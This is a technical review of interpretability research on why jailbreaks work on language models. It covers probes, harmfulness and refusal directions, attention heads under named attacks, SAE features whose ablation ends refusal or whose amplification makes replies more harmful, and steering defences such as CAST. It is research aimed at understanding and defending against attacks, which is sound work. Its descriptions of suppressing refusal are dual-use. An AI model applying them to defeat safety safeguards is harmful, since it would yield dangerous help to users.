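Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) concluded in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* that different attacks exploit different features. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful prompts and recorded which attempts succeeded in five models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. (Their total of 10,800 attempts would fit if it also includes the 300 unmodified prompts.) They then trained probes, small classifiers that read activations, to predict from the prompt's last token whether an attempt would succeed. On held-out examples of attacks seen in training, the probes were over 80% accurate for three models and at least 70% accurate for the other two,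 compared with 50% for guessing.

For the transfer test, probes were trained on nine of the ten most successful attacks and tested on the tenth. Mean accuracy was typically under 70%, and accuracy on individual attacks was often below the guessing baseline. Linear and non-linear probes both transferred poorly. All the probes transferred better in the Mistral model, which had no explicit safety fine-tuning.

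The probes may have failed because they learned to recognise particular attacks instead of what makes them succeed, so these failures don't necessarily mean that the attacks work differently. Some attacks succeed far more often than others, with the median attack on Llama 3.1 8B succeeding 4% of the time and the best one 40%. Ball and colleagues had also found that activations group clearly by attack type. A probe can therefore predict success fairly well by identifying the attack, but this doesn't help it with an attack it has never seen.

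Accuracy also depends on the probe's threshold for predicting success. Suppose the threshold is 0, and successes normally score 1 and failures −1. If a new attack raises every score by 3, successes score 4 and failures 2, so the probe predicts success for every attempt. If most of the attempts failed, it does worse than guessing, although its scores still separate the two groups perfectly. Kirch and colleagues report accuracy for the transfer test. AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, would have shown whether this happened.

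Kirch and colleagues acknowledge that universal features might exist that their probes could not find. They also used the probes to steer the models, at strengths chosen to preserve MMLU scores. Steering with a non-linear probe changed harmful compliance more than steering with a linear one. Steering activations away from predicted jailbreak success lowered compliance more than a simple round of safety fine-tuning on the same data. But the test prompts were 100 harmful requests with no attack applied, so the result does not show whether steering would work on an unseen attack. Ball and colleagues did test whether steering transfers between attacks, but Kirch and colleagues tested only whether prediction does, and Kwon's forced-opening experiments showed that the same direction can be good for one of these uses and bad for the other.

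### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

Another way to compare attacks is by which signals they change. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) separated the harmfulness and refusal signals by reading activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, which ends with the chat template's closing tokens. The model has processed the entire request by both points.

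Harmfulness and refusal usually go together, so Zhao and colleagues looked at the model's mistakes to tell them apart. When the model answered a harmful prompt, its activations at the last instruction token resembled those for other harmful prompts, but at the last token of the whole prompt they resembled those for harmless prompts that the model answered. Harmless prompts that the model wrongly refused showed the reverse pattern. The earlier position appears to represent harmfulness, and the later one the decision to refuse.

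A difference in means at each position gave a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction, with a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in Llama 2. Adding either one makes the model refuse harmless requests, so ordinary steering can't tell them apart. To separate them, the team asked the model whether a request could cause harm and told it to answer "Certainly" or "No". A push towards seeing harm and a push towards refusing now favour different words:

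| Request | Edit | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | None | No |
| Harmless | Add harmfulness direction | Certainly |
| Harmless | Add refusal direction | No |
| Harmful | None | Certainly |
| Harmful | Subtract harmfulness direction | No |
| Harmful | Add refusal direction | No |

The second row is the most informative. The harmfulness direction reversed the answer, whereas a direction that simply promoted refusing words would have strengthened the "No". In the last row, pushing towards refusal made the model deny that a harmful request was harmful. This odd result makes sense if the refusal direction mainly promotes negative words, which is roughly how Zhao and colleagues interpret it. The direction may therefore control something shallower than refusal.

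After separating the two signals, Zhao and colleagues found that certain jailbreaks reduce the refusal signal while the model still represents the request as harmful. Fine-tuning a model to accept harmful instructions also had little effect on the harmfulness signal. They used this signal to build a detector called Latent Guard, which classifies a prompt by its position relative to the harmful and harmless groups. Across several jailbreak methods, it matched or outperformed Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model trained for the purpose. For persuasive rewriting on Qwen 2, Latent Guard's accuracy was 75%, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3. However, this kind of detector depends on the attack leaving the harmfulness signal intact.

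Ball and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction from harmful requests and harmless rewrites of them, then measured how closely the activation at the end of the instruction aligned with it. Most of the effective jailbreaks reduced this alignment, most strongly in Vicuna 13B and least in MPT 7B. But the size of the reduction did not predict success. An attack that hides the request among poetry tasks caused one of the largest reductions and succeeded only 30% to 63% of the time, while an evil-persona attack on Qwen caused a smaller reduction and succeeded 97% of the time.

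The two teams may disagree partly because they measured at different positions. Ball and colleagues read the activation at the tag that closes the instruction, which is a template token. Zhao and colleagues locate the refusal signal at such tokens, so some of the apparent fall in harmfulness could be a fall in refusal. Aware that Arditi and colleagues had linked this position to refusal, Ball and colleagues repeated the analysis with a direction averaged over all the instruction's tokens. The falls remained but were generally smaller, except in MPT.

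Attacks also differ in which signals they lower. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *HARC* that a persona attack lowered the refusal signal, a rewriting attack lowered the harmfulness signal, and a code attack lowered both. On that evidence, Zhao's and Ball's findings can both be right, but for different attacks.

### Attention heads and features under attack

*JailbreakLens* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2024) compared seven attacks in five Llama and Vicuna models, down to single attention heads. It measured how far each head's output pushes the model towards a refusing word such as "Sorry" and away from an agreeing one such as "Sure". In Llama 2 7B, a head in layer 21 contributed most to refusal and a head in layer 26 contributed most to agreement. On the scale used below, 1 is the refusal head's activity on plain harmful prompts and the agreement head's activity on harmless ones.

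| Prompt | Refusal head | Agreement head |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | −0.08 | 1.00 |
| Harmful, no attack | 1.00 | −0.02 |
| GCG (optimised suffix) | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| PAIR (rewriting by other models) | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| AutoDAN (evolved prompt) | 0.76 | 0.02 |
| GPTFuzz (mutated template) | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| CodeChameleon (code task) | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| ReNeLLM (rewriting inside a task) | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| DeepInception (layered fiction) | 0.10 | 1.00 |

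In Llama 2 7B, GCG and PAIR activated the agreement head and left the refusal head almost unchanged. AutoDAN and GPTFuzz weakened the refusal head but hardly activated the agreement head. The other three attacks weakened the refusal head and activated the agreement head. He et al. conclude that every attack suppresses refusal and enhances agreement, but the Llama 2 figures for GCG and PAIR don't support this. An attack's effects can also vary by model. ReNeLLM and CodeChameleon cut the refusal head's activation by more than half in Llama 2 but left it at full strength in Vicuna 7B.

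The same team trained probes to separate harmful from harmless prompts and applied them to the attacks. The more an attack shifted the two heads, the more likely the probe was to classify the prompt as safe, with correlations of 0.64 to 0.79 across the five models. Some correlation is expected because the heads write into the residual stream that the probe reads. He et al. identified the heads by their contribution to the output but did not switch them off to test whether refusal depended on them. It may not, since Kwon found no single head in Qwen 2.5 1.5B whose removal ended refusal.

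They also followed the signals through the response. In some successful attacks, the model began by refusing but gave the harmful answer anyway. In one AutoDAN example, the refusal head was active for the first few words, and then its activity faded. Someone who measured the signals only at the end of the prompt would have concluded that this attack had failed.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), published in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, traced one partly successful jailbreak of Claude 3.5 Haiku in much finer detail. It used attribution graphs, which map how the features active on a single prompt contribute to one another and to the next output token. The jailbreak asked for weapon instructions but disguised the weapon's name, so the model had to work it out.

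When the researchers asked for the instructions directly, features for the weapon combined with the idea of making it and activated features for harmful requests, which led to a refusal. With the disguised version, the model produced the weapon's name in fragments and never combined them internally, so it did not recognise the request as harmful. Even after it had written the name, two features that might have led to refusal reached only about 30% and 10% of their levels on the direct request. The researchers suspected that the model had not yet connected the weapon with the request to make it. When they tested this by activating a feature for making the weapon at that point, the harmful-request features became active and the model could refuse at once. Activating features for the weapon in general raised the chance of refusal to only 6%.

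The missing harmfulness feature appeared once the model began its answer by restating the request. By then the model was already in the middle of a sentence, and grammatical consistency seems to have kept it going until the sentence ended, when it refused. In this attack, an edit that relies on a harmfulness signal at the end of the prompt would have almost no signal to act on, but one that also acts during the response might work.

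This analysis covers one prompt on one model, and attribution graphs don't show what determines which tokens the model attends to. The researchers warn that the mechanisms of one jailbreak may not generalise to others.

Chen and Lindsey (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, traced a failed variant of the same jailbreak. The model refused it for a different reason from the direct request, since features for making the weapon played no visible part. Chen and Lindsey had expected the variant to fall somewhere between the direct request and the successful attack. The model even refused a harmless question about how to detect the weapon when the weapon's name was disguised in the same way, though it answered when the name appeared normally. The graph led back mostly to error terms, the part of the computation that the features don't capture, so the cause remains unknown. Chen and Lindsey present this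 result as preliminary, but it shows that similar refusals can have different causes, and the same could easily be true of successful attacks.

Refusal also seems to fail in more than one way on translated requests. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) tested harmful requests in 18 languages on three models. For languages with a moderate amount of training data, such as Turkish and Hindi, a probe could still detect harm, but the activations often did not extend far enough along the refusal direction to trigger a refusal. For Yoruba and Zulu, which have much less data, the probe's accuracy fell towards chance in the late layers, so the harmfulness signal had broken down. Yet one direction separated harmful from harmless prompts in most of the languages. The paper also proposes mechanisms for text in an unfamiliar script and for mixed-language prompts, but these are closer to conjecture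 because most of its internal measurements used ordinary translations.

A competing task can also suppress refusal. When *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* tested dangerous questions in multiple-choice form, Llama 3.1 8B almost always picked a letter, even for questions it usually refused in open form. Switching off the ten heads that most promoted answer letters raised the probability of a refusing first word from under 1% to about 5%. Switching off random heads in the same layers had almost no effect. The rise is small, but it suggests that choosing a letter competes with refusing.

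### What the transfer of steering proves

A simple example shows how one vector can undo nearly all of these attacks, even though they work in such different ways. Suppose a model refuses when the strength of its harm signal minus the strength of its tendency to agree is greater than 1. A plain harmful request gives a harm signal of 2 and a tendency to agree of 0, so the model refuses.

Attack A hides the harm and gives (0, 0). Attack B leaves the harm signal alone but promotes agreement, giving (2, 2). Harm minus agreement is 0 in both cases, so both attacks succeed. Computed by Ball and colleagues' method, the jailbreak vectors are (−2, 0) for A and (0, 2) for B. They are perpendicular, and the attacks have no internal change in common. An ordinary harmless request gives (0, 0). Subtracting the vectors has these effects:

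| Prompt | Vector subtracted | New activation | Harm minus agreement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | A | (2, 0) | 2 | Refuses |
| Attack A | B | (0, −2) | 2 | Refuses |
| Attack B | A | (4, 2) | 2 | Refuses |
| Attack B | B | (2, 0) | 2 | Refuses |
| Harmless request | A | (2, 0) | 2 | Refuses |
| Harmless request | B | (0, −2) | 2 | Refuses |

The vectors transfer perfectly between the attacks, although the attacks share no mechanism. Subtracting B's vector from the activations under attack A makes the model so disagreeable that it refuses both the harmful request and the harmless one, without restoring the hidden harm signal. The lack of a test on harmless prompts therefore makes it impossible to tell a vector that reverses an attack's effect from one that simply pushes the model towards refusal.

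The real jailbreak vectors overlapped, with similarities of around 0.5. But Ball and colleagues built them from successful attacks and measured them at the end of the prompt. By that point, many of these attacks will have weakened whatever leads to refusal, even if they did so in different ways. The overlap could reflect this shared result, or even a side effect of wrapping a request in extra instructions.

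One result in Ball and colleagues' appendix supports the view that a general push towards refusal is enough to weaken other attacks. Translating requests into Italian succeeded as an attack only 4% of the time in Vicuna 13B, 12% in Vicuna 7B and 1% in Qwen. Yet subtracting the Italian vector from other, successful attacks cut their success rate from 100% to averages of about 36%, 15% and 4% in the same three models, compared with 66%, 57% and 61% for the random vector. An attack that rarely succeeds can't share much of a successful mechanism with the others. The team scaled all vectors to the same length, which may have magnified a slight push against refusal in the Italian one. Even so, the simplest explanation is that subtracting it pushes the model towards refusal, however the other attacks work.

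Kirch and colleagues' probes failed to transfer, which is also weak evidence, but for the opposite conclusion, that attacks take different routes. The two results are compatible if those routes lead to a similar end state, in which the signals for refusal are too weak or the signals for agreement too strong. Studies that measured particular signals provide better evidence for different routes, such as the separate readings of harm and refusal and the trace of the Haiku jailbreak.

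A stronger test of a shared cause would restore one signal at a time. In the example, setting the harm signal back to 2, its value on the plain request, would make the model refuse attack A but wouldn't affect attack B, where the signal is already 2. The Anthropic researchers did something close to this for one attack. They activated the missing feature, and the model refused.

A defence doesn't have to reverse the cause of an attack. A general push towards refusal might be enough if it spared harmless prompts, but whether it can depends on how the attack works. Under attack B the harm signal is still high, so an edit could use it to decide when to push. Under attack A the activation is identical to that of a harmless request, so no edit at that point could make the model refuse the attack and still answer the harmless request. The defence would have to read an earlier token or another layer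 where the two still differ, or wait until the harm appears in the response.

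## Finding sparse autoencoder features tied to refusal and harm

An edit that pushes towards refusal only when the model detects harm needs separate directions for harm and refusal, and a difference in means tends to mix the two. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) might supply those directions, since each feature has its own, but researchers have to find the few relevant features among a huge number of candidates. One widely used set of SAEs for Gemma 2 2B has 16,384 features at each of the model's 26 layers, or about 426,000 in total.

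### Labels and rankings

The easiest way to choose features is to read descriptions of them. Another language model writes a short label for each feature, based on the passages on which the feature is most active. Neuronpedia, a public website, hosts such labels for many open SAEs. *SAFER* (2025) used a variant of this method on a reward model, which scores replies so that another model can learn from the scores. It took the features whose activity differed most between preferred and rejected replies, had GPT-4o rate each one's relevance to safety, and kept those rated 5, the top score.

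This kind of label summarises the text that activates a feature, but it is not evidence of how the model uses the feature. For example, a feature labelled "violent crime" could be active on every murder mystery without influencing refusal, and refusal could depend on a feature that is most active on mundane text.

Ranking features by their activity has a similar weakness. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, tested four ranking rules on sentiment, toxicity and conflicts between a prompt and the model's knowledge. Steering with more of the top-ranked features helped at first, then stopped helping or made things worse. They also built 32 mixtures by keeping the top 50 features and drawing another 50 at random from the next 100. Some of these mixtures beat the top 100, though this would happen fairly often even if rank made no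 difference in that range.

They attribute this to feature splitting, in which an SAE divides one concept among several similar features. Some of these features rank low but still steer the model well. When Liu and colleagues added close neighbours of the top features, success rates rose by up to 4.5 percentage points, but usually by less than two.

### Input features and output features

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, separated features that respond to particular text from features that change what the model writes. For each feature, they multiplied its direction by the matrix that converts final activations into token scores, and listed the 20 tokens it favoured most. The input score is the share of the feature's most activating tokens that are on this list. The output score measures whether amplifying the feature makes the model produce the listed tokens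 after a neutral opening:

P = (1 − r/|V|) × p

output score = P(amplified) − P(unedited)

Here p is the probability of the highest-ranked token from the list, r is its rank among all tokens, and |V| is the vocabulary size. In practice, the rank has little effect. With a vocabulary of 250,000 tokens, a rank of 1,000 lowers P by only 0.4%, so the score is close to the gain in probability.

A feature at layer 8 of Gemma 2 2B was active on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82 but an output score of almost zero. Amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if "primary" had just appeared in the text. A feature at layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Amplifying it by the right amount made the model write a fluent story that mentioned hair.

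Few features scored high on both measures. In random samples of 100 features per layer, those in the first half of the model mostly had high input scores and output scores near zero. Features in the last third showed the reverse, and those in between scored low on both. Discarding features with low output scores roughly doubled the number of listed tokens in the steered text, while discarding random features did not help. This test is partly circular because the same token list is used to calculate the output score and to measure success.

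AxBench, a separate steering benchmark, avoids the circularity. After filtering, SAE steering scored 0.546 and 0.470 at two layers of Gemma 2 9B, about three times the 0.191 and 0.140 reported in the AxBench paper. But Arad and colleagues got 0.293 and 0.387 in their own runs without filtering, so the filter accounts for gains of 86% and 21%. Prompting the model to include the concept scored about 1.07.

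The output score suits concepts with obvious words, such as hair. But refusals can begin in many ways, and a model that recognises harm need not produce any particular word. A harm feature that works by activating refusal features in later layers could have an output score near zero even if refusal depends on it. A better test for safety features is to edit the feature and judge the whole reply.

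### Searching near the refusal direction

Prakash, Yeo and colleagues ran such a search on the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B (*Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, 2026). They computed a refusal direction for each model and collected the features at each layer that were closest to it in direction. In Gemma, they enlarged this pool for each harmful prompt until ablating it made the model comply, as judged by the HarmBench classifier, which recognises harmful replies. In Llama, they had to keep the pool small because ablating many features produced nonsense.

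A pool chosen by direction will include features that make no difference, so the team pruned it. As a quick measure of refusal, they used the probability that the reply begins with "I", as in "I cannot". Starting with the whole pool ablated, they restored five features at a time and kept a group as critical if restoring it changed this probability by a large enough fraction:

relative change = |P(before) − P(after)| / P(before)

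Because the change is relative, a group can pass without restoring refusal. A rise from 0.010 to 0.018 is a relative change of 0.8, which meets the strictest threshold the team tried, although the model would still almost never begin with "I". A group of five can also pass because of one feature, even if the other four have no effect. The team reduced this problem by repeating the search with three random seeds and keeping only the features that passed each time. The team calls the final set minimal, but it isn't necessarily so, even though it is smaller than the pool.

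| | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts tested | 861 | 861 |
| Answered by the unedited model | 4 | 71 |
| Answered with critical features ablated | about 284 | about 603 |
| Critical features over all prompts | 2,538 | 110 |
| Critical features inactive on the prompts | 1,656 | 77 |
| Answered when the inactive ones were not ablated | 103 | 372 |

As a control, Prakash and colleagues ablated the same number of randomly chosen active features for each prompt. Llama then gave no harmful answers and Gemma gave five, so the critical features matter more than random ones. They also tried ablating features chosen only because they were active on several tokens of the harmful prompt. The attack success rate was then at most 10% in Gemma and 7% in Llama. Unedited Llama already had a rate of 8%, so activity on a harmful prompt was almost useless for finding the features that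 refusal depended on.

### Dormant features

Surprisingly, about two-thirds of the critical features were inactive on the harmful prompts. Ablating an inactive feature should do nothing, yet far fewer attacks succeeded when the team didn't ablate them. The team attributes this to dormant features switching on when others are ablated and helping to maintain the refusal. Interpretability researchers call this kind of compensation the hydra effect.

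The team checked by ablating only the active features and measuring the dormant ones. In Llama, 74% of the dormant features became active on the fixed tokens of the chat template, and about 97% of these were active on the marker that begins the text. This is an odd place for a backup refusal mechanism because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The activation at the first token is therefore the same for every request unless an edit changes it, and it can't indicate that a particular request is harmful. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Yeo, Prakash and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by largely the same group, excluded the first token because its activations were abnormally large and uninformative.

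In Llama, then, the dormant features may be reacting to the disturbance that the ablation itself causes. The evidence for real redundancy is stronger in Gemma, where these features became active on a wider range of tokens. Amplifying them at the first token made Gemma describe meditation as potentially harmful and, at higher strengths, refuse to discuss it. The same experiment in Llama produced only stray uses of "no".

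Either way, the result is a reason to interpret ablation tests cautiously. A feature can appear unnecessary because another takes over when it is ablated. A list of the features active on a prompt can also miss some that become important only after an edit.

### Features that work together

The last step of the search looked for features that matter in combination. The team trained a factorization machine on the SAE activations for harmful and harmless prompts. This model gives each feature a weight wᵢ and a short vector vᵢ, and computes

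score = w₀ + Σ wᵢxᵢ + Σ (vᵢ·vⱼ)xᵢxⱼ

where xᵢ is the activity of feature i and the last sum runs over pairs. Suppose two features have weights of zero, activities of 2 and 3, and vectors whose dot product is 0.5. Together they add 0.5 × 2 × 3 = 3 to the score, although either one alone would add nothing. A linear probe has no such term.

The team added features whose vectors resembled those of the critical ones. Ablating only the added features ended refusal in 330 of 372 cases in Llama, but in just 8 cases in Gemma. In Llama, it also switched off an average of 12% of the active critical features and cut the activity of the rest by 81%. The two sets therefore seem to act in sequence more than as backups for each other, because a backup would have maintained refusal.

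Features ranked by a linear probe's weights ended refusal for fewer prompts in Llama (101) than features chosen with a factorization machine did. Prakash and colleagues take this gap as evidence that refusal features interact non-linearly. But they chose the factorization machine's features by their similarity to features already known to affect refusal, and the probe's ranking didn't use that information. A fair comparison would give it to both methods.

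### Harm features and refusal features

If harm and refusal have separate features, the harm features should come before the refusal features. *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* describes three stages. Early and middle layers compute whether the model should refuse, middle layers write the result along the refusal direction, and later layers use it to produce the refusal.

Yeo and colleagues tried to separate the first two stages in the same two models. They also began with features near the refusal direction, then ranked them by attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate how much each feature shifts the first word of the reply from "I" to the opening of a compliant answer. Together, the two steps found features that affected refusal in both models. Selecting features by closeness to the direction alone worked in Llama but failed in Gemma. Attribution patching alone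 mostly did poorly, probably because a single word is a poor measure of a whole refusal. The team chose and tested the features on the same prompts, so these comparisons show which method can find influential features but not whether the features would work on new prompts.

In the main experiment, they ran the search separately on seven categories of harm. Seven features in Gemma and ten in Llama appeared in every category's list. Changing these shared features weakened refusal much more than changing the features specific to one category, even on prompts from that category. The shared features seem to be part of the refusal process, while the category-specific ones seem to represent particular harms, such as violence or drugs. A shared process might also help explain why Joad and colleagues got nearly the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal when they steered along distinct directions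 for different kinds of refusal.

However, the comparison favored the shared features, because the team held each group at its original values while changing the other. If harm features cause refusal by activating the shared ones, holding the shared ones fixed blocks that effect. The specific features would then show a weak effect even if they were important.

Suppressing the harm features also suppressed the refusal features, at a rate of 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama, compared with 5% and 19% for random features. The probability of a response beginning with "I" fell by 0.71 in Gemma and 0.37 in Llama, compared with 0.06 and 0.04 for random features. Zhao and colleagues had separated harm from refusal by reading different tokens, and this experiment adds causal evidence that harm leads to refusal.

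Yeo's group also reports that jailbreaks suppress particular refusal features, and that probes trained on refusal features generalise better to unfamiliar adversarial prompts. This makes the features promising for defence, but the probe result concerns classifying prompts, not editing the model.

### Starting from the harmful words in a prompt

In *From Concept-Aligned Tokens to Vulnerable Features*, Das, Chadha and colleagues (2026) looked instead for features whose amplification makes replies more harmful. They took 265 prompts covering 14 categories of harm from BeaverTails, a safety dataset, and used the model Grok to extract the harmful concepts from the unsafe reply paired with each prompt. They then found the prompt tokens whose activations at layer 20 pointed in a similar direction to those concepts, identified the SAE features active on those tokens, and grouped features that were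 active together.

The researchers amplified a group's top three features in Gemma 2 2B, one layer at a time, and had Grok score each reply for harmfulness from 1 to 5. Of 10,306 steered replies to the original prompts, 17.4% scored higher than the unsteered reply. When the unsteered reply scored 1, steering raised the score to 5 in 3.7% of cases and to 4 in another 1.1%. The increases were concentrated in layers 14 to 25, the last 12 of the model's 26. Groups found from the single most harm-related token worked about as well as groups found from all the harm-related tokens.

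The main control applied the same features to harmless rewrites of the prompts, which Grok also wrote. Only 6.0% of 10,307 replies scored higher. Das and colleagues conclude that the features are largely specific to the harmful prompts. But a simpler explanation is that disturbing a model can break its caution and produce a harmful answer only if the request is harmful, so even random features might show the same gap.

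The paper should therefore have included a control that amplified random features at the same strength, but it reports none. The omission is more serious because one of the most effective groups at layer 23, found from a prompt about financial crime, had labels about weather forecasts, code for the graphics library OpenGL, and mathematical symbols. These labels could be wrong, as many of Prakash's may be. But without the random control, the features could also have worked just because any strong push at that layer disrupts the model. The success of single-token groups is similarly ambiguous. It could mean that one token is enough to find the right features or that the exact choice hardly matters.

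The concentration in late layers also may not be specific to harm, because features in the last third of Gemma 2 2B tend to have the strongest direct effects on output whatever they represent, as Arad's random samples showed. The steered model appears to have been the base version of Gemma 2 2B, which lacks the fine-tuning that teaches a model to refuse. If so, a higher score would often mean a more detailed continuation rather than a broken refusal. When the team tried the instruction-tuned 9B version, the effects were weak. Scores increased on at most two or three prompts per category at any layer, and in one set-up steering affected the harmless rewrites more than the originals.

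Using Grok as an automated judge adds further uncertainty. It also picked the harmful concepts and wrote the harmless prompts, so a quirk in how it assesses harm could affect every step. The main measure counted increases in score without comparing them with decreases, so some increases could be noise, especially those of a single point. The jumps from 1 to 5 are less likely to be noise. They show that feature edits can make this small model's replies far more harmful, but they don't show that the edited features represent harm.

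### Features for the wording of a refusal

A feature can also track how a refusal sounds. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, tested Qwen3 1.7B on factual questions that it often couldn't answer. The model refused 147 of 784 questions and answered 402 incorrectly. Kazei trained a probe on the activation just before the reply to distinguish refusals from wrong answers, then used an SAE with 32,768 features to break down the probe's direction.

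The direction split mostly into features for tone and phrasing, including hedging about the present moment, official-sounding language, politeness, first-person wording and apology. One feature promoted the word "As", which begins this model's usual refusal, "As of my knowledge cutoff". The feature was active on every refusal, but also on 49% of the wrong answers.

Kazei steered along the "As" feature's direction on 30 questions that the model had answered wrongly. With strong enough steering, the most likely first word was a refusal opening on all 30 questions, up from none. Steering along random directions at similar strengths had no comparable effect. The apology feature was active on 97% of refusals, but steering along it never made the model begin with an apology. So a feature can be a strong sign of refusal without having the effect one would expect from its label.

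Even the "As" feature had less effect on refusal than the first-word result suggests. Only about a third of the steered replies were refusals, and the rest went on to answer. Forcing the model to begin with the same words, without changing its activations, produced refusals about as often. The feature apparently determines the opening words, and the model then continues from them.

These refusals were due to missing knowledge, and Kazei did not test whether harmful requests involve the same features. The SAE also explained only about half of the variance in the activations, so it may have missed other features involved in the decision. The experiment used activations from the last layer, where features probably relate to the next word. A harm feature, if the model has one, is more likely to appear in an earlier layer.

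The finding still matters for the safety searches because both Prakash's and Yeo's groups selected features using the probability of "I". That measure will favour features for the opening of a refusal over features for the reason behind it. Both groups guarded against this by classifying complete replies. Openings also matter for safety, since forcing one nearly eliminated refusals in Kwon's experiment. But a feature that restores "I cannot" at the start of a reply might fail against a jailbreak that lets the model refuse first and then comply.

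### Harm, topic or style

Across these searches, a feature's activity and label are poor guides to its effect. Prakash and colleagues found that most of their critical features had labels about programming or punctuation, and only some had labels about harm or violence. Three people then read feature descriptions and example passages and chose the harm categories that applied. Their majority choices agreed only 13.42% of the time with the categories in which the features were active. Part of this mismatch comes from a lenient rule that assigned a feature to every category in which it was active at all, so a feature for question marks could have been assigned to all of them.

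They also agree that safety refusal involves multiple features, from a shared core of seven or ten to thousands across many prompts. These counts depend on the SAE, the threshold and whether the search runs prompt by prompt, so they don't estimate how many refusal features a model has. The two most careful searches share authors, models and SAEs. Both start from the refusal direction, so they would miss any feature that affects refusal but points in a different direction, which could include many harm features in early layers.

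Better prompts could separate harm from topic. A feature that is active on both a request to poison someone and a question about treating poisoning represents the topic. One that is active only on the first might represent harm, but it could also reflect phrasing or the model's decision to refuse. Rewording the request would test whether the feature reflects phrasing. Using harmful requests that the model answers, as Zhao and colleagues did, would test whether it reflects the decision to refuse. A defence that amplifies a topic feature could make the model refuse the question about treatment as well, and one that amplifies a style feature could make it apologise and then help with the poisoning.

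## Defence trials that steer along whole activation directions

A defence can steer along one direction computed from whole activations, such as a difference in means, without searching for features. This can easily push a model towards refusal, but it is hard to do so without also making the model refuse harmless requests.

### Why constant steering refuses harmless requests

Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, set out the basic method. They took multiple-choice questions in which one answer refuses and the other complies, and ran the model on each question twice, once with each answer letter at the end. The steering vector is the average difference between the activations at the letter:

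v = mean[h(question + refusing answer) − h(question + complying answer)]

The two versions differ by one token, so the subtraction removes the question's topic. As the model replies, the method adds αv at one layer for every token after the user's prompt.

In Llama 2 13B Chat, adding the vector raised the average probability of the refusing answer on 50 held-out questions from 0.78 to 0.86. The vector had less effect on free-written replies. GPT-4 gave the 7B model's replies the same average refusal score, 4.62 out of 10, with and without it. Larger multipliers made the text worse. Even at the normal strength, the refusal vector cut the 13B model's average probability of a correct MMLU answer from 0.63 to 0.59. This loss is bigger than it looks because each question had only two options, so guessing would score 0.5.

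The method adds the same vector v for every prompt. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points out that this takes no account of how much of the behaviour is already present. Suppose a model refuses when its value along v is above 1, and that this value is 0.2 for jailbreaks and 0.4 for harmless requests. Adding 0.9 raises the jailbreaks to 1.1 and the harmless requests to 1.3, so the model refuses both. Adding a constant works like lowering the threshold for refusal, so it can't change which prompts are closest to being refused.

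In *AlphaSteer*, Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested the side effects of adding a constant refusal vector to Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. The models then refused at least 96% of the prompts from each of seven jailbreaks. But on XSTest, a set of safe questions that sound dangerous (such as how to kill a Python process), the share that Llama answered fell from 92% to 4%. Qwen's GSM8K maths score fell from 96% to 1%.

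### Steering only when a condition is met

Conditional activation steering (CAST) adds the refusal vector only to prompts that pass a test. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, use a second vector c, the condition vector, to represent a class of prompts. They take the part of the activation that lies along c and compute its cosine similarity with the whole activation:

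p = (c·h / c·c) c

s = cos(h, p)

The method adds αv when s is above a threshold θ or, for some models, when s is below θ. The similarity s is the absolute value of the cosine between h and c, so the test ignores which way along c the activation points. (In practice, the team applies tanh to p first.) The method checks the condition once, while the model reads the prompt, and then steers either the whole reply or none of it, so it can't react to harm that first appears in the reply.

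To find c, the team had a language model write 4,050 harmful prompts modelled on Sorry-Bench, a set of harmful requests in 45 categories. They paired these with harmless Alpaca instructions, averaged the activations over each prompt's tokens, and took the main direction of variation. They then used a grid search to choose the layer, the threshold, and whether to steer above or below that threshold. For Hermes 2 Pro, the selected rule was to steer when s was below 0.048 at layer 7. Thresholds don't carry over between models, and Zephyr's best values were between 0.4 and 0.6.

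The team tested the method on 450 new Sorry-Bench prompts and 500 new Alpaca prompts. The table gives the percentage that each model refused:

| Model | Harmful: unedited | Constant | CAST | Harmless: unedited | Constant | CAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 1.8B | 46 | 100 | 91 | 0 | 96 | 2 |
| Qwen 1.5 32B | 81 | 84 | 87 | 3 | 81 | 3 |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19 | 98 | 83 | 1 | 92 | 2 |
| Zephyr Beta | 36 | 99 | 88 | 0 | 95 | 7 |
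| OLMo SFT | 53 | 93 | 86 | 5 | 90 | 6 |
| NeuralDaredevil | 26 | 99 | 83 | 2 | 99 | 3 |
| Danube 3 | 46 | 77 | 70 | 1 | 46 | 2 |

CAST kept most of the gain from constant steering and nearly removed the over-refusal that constant steering caused. But the test was easy because it contained no jailbreaks, its harmful and harmless prompts came from the same sources as the fitting data, and few Alpaca instructions sound dangerous. The main experiments measured only refusal, not capability.

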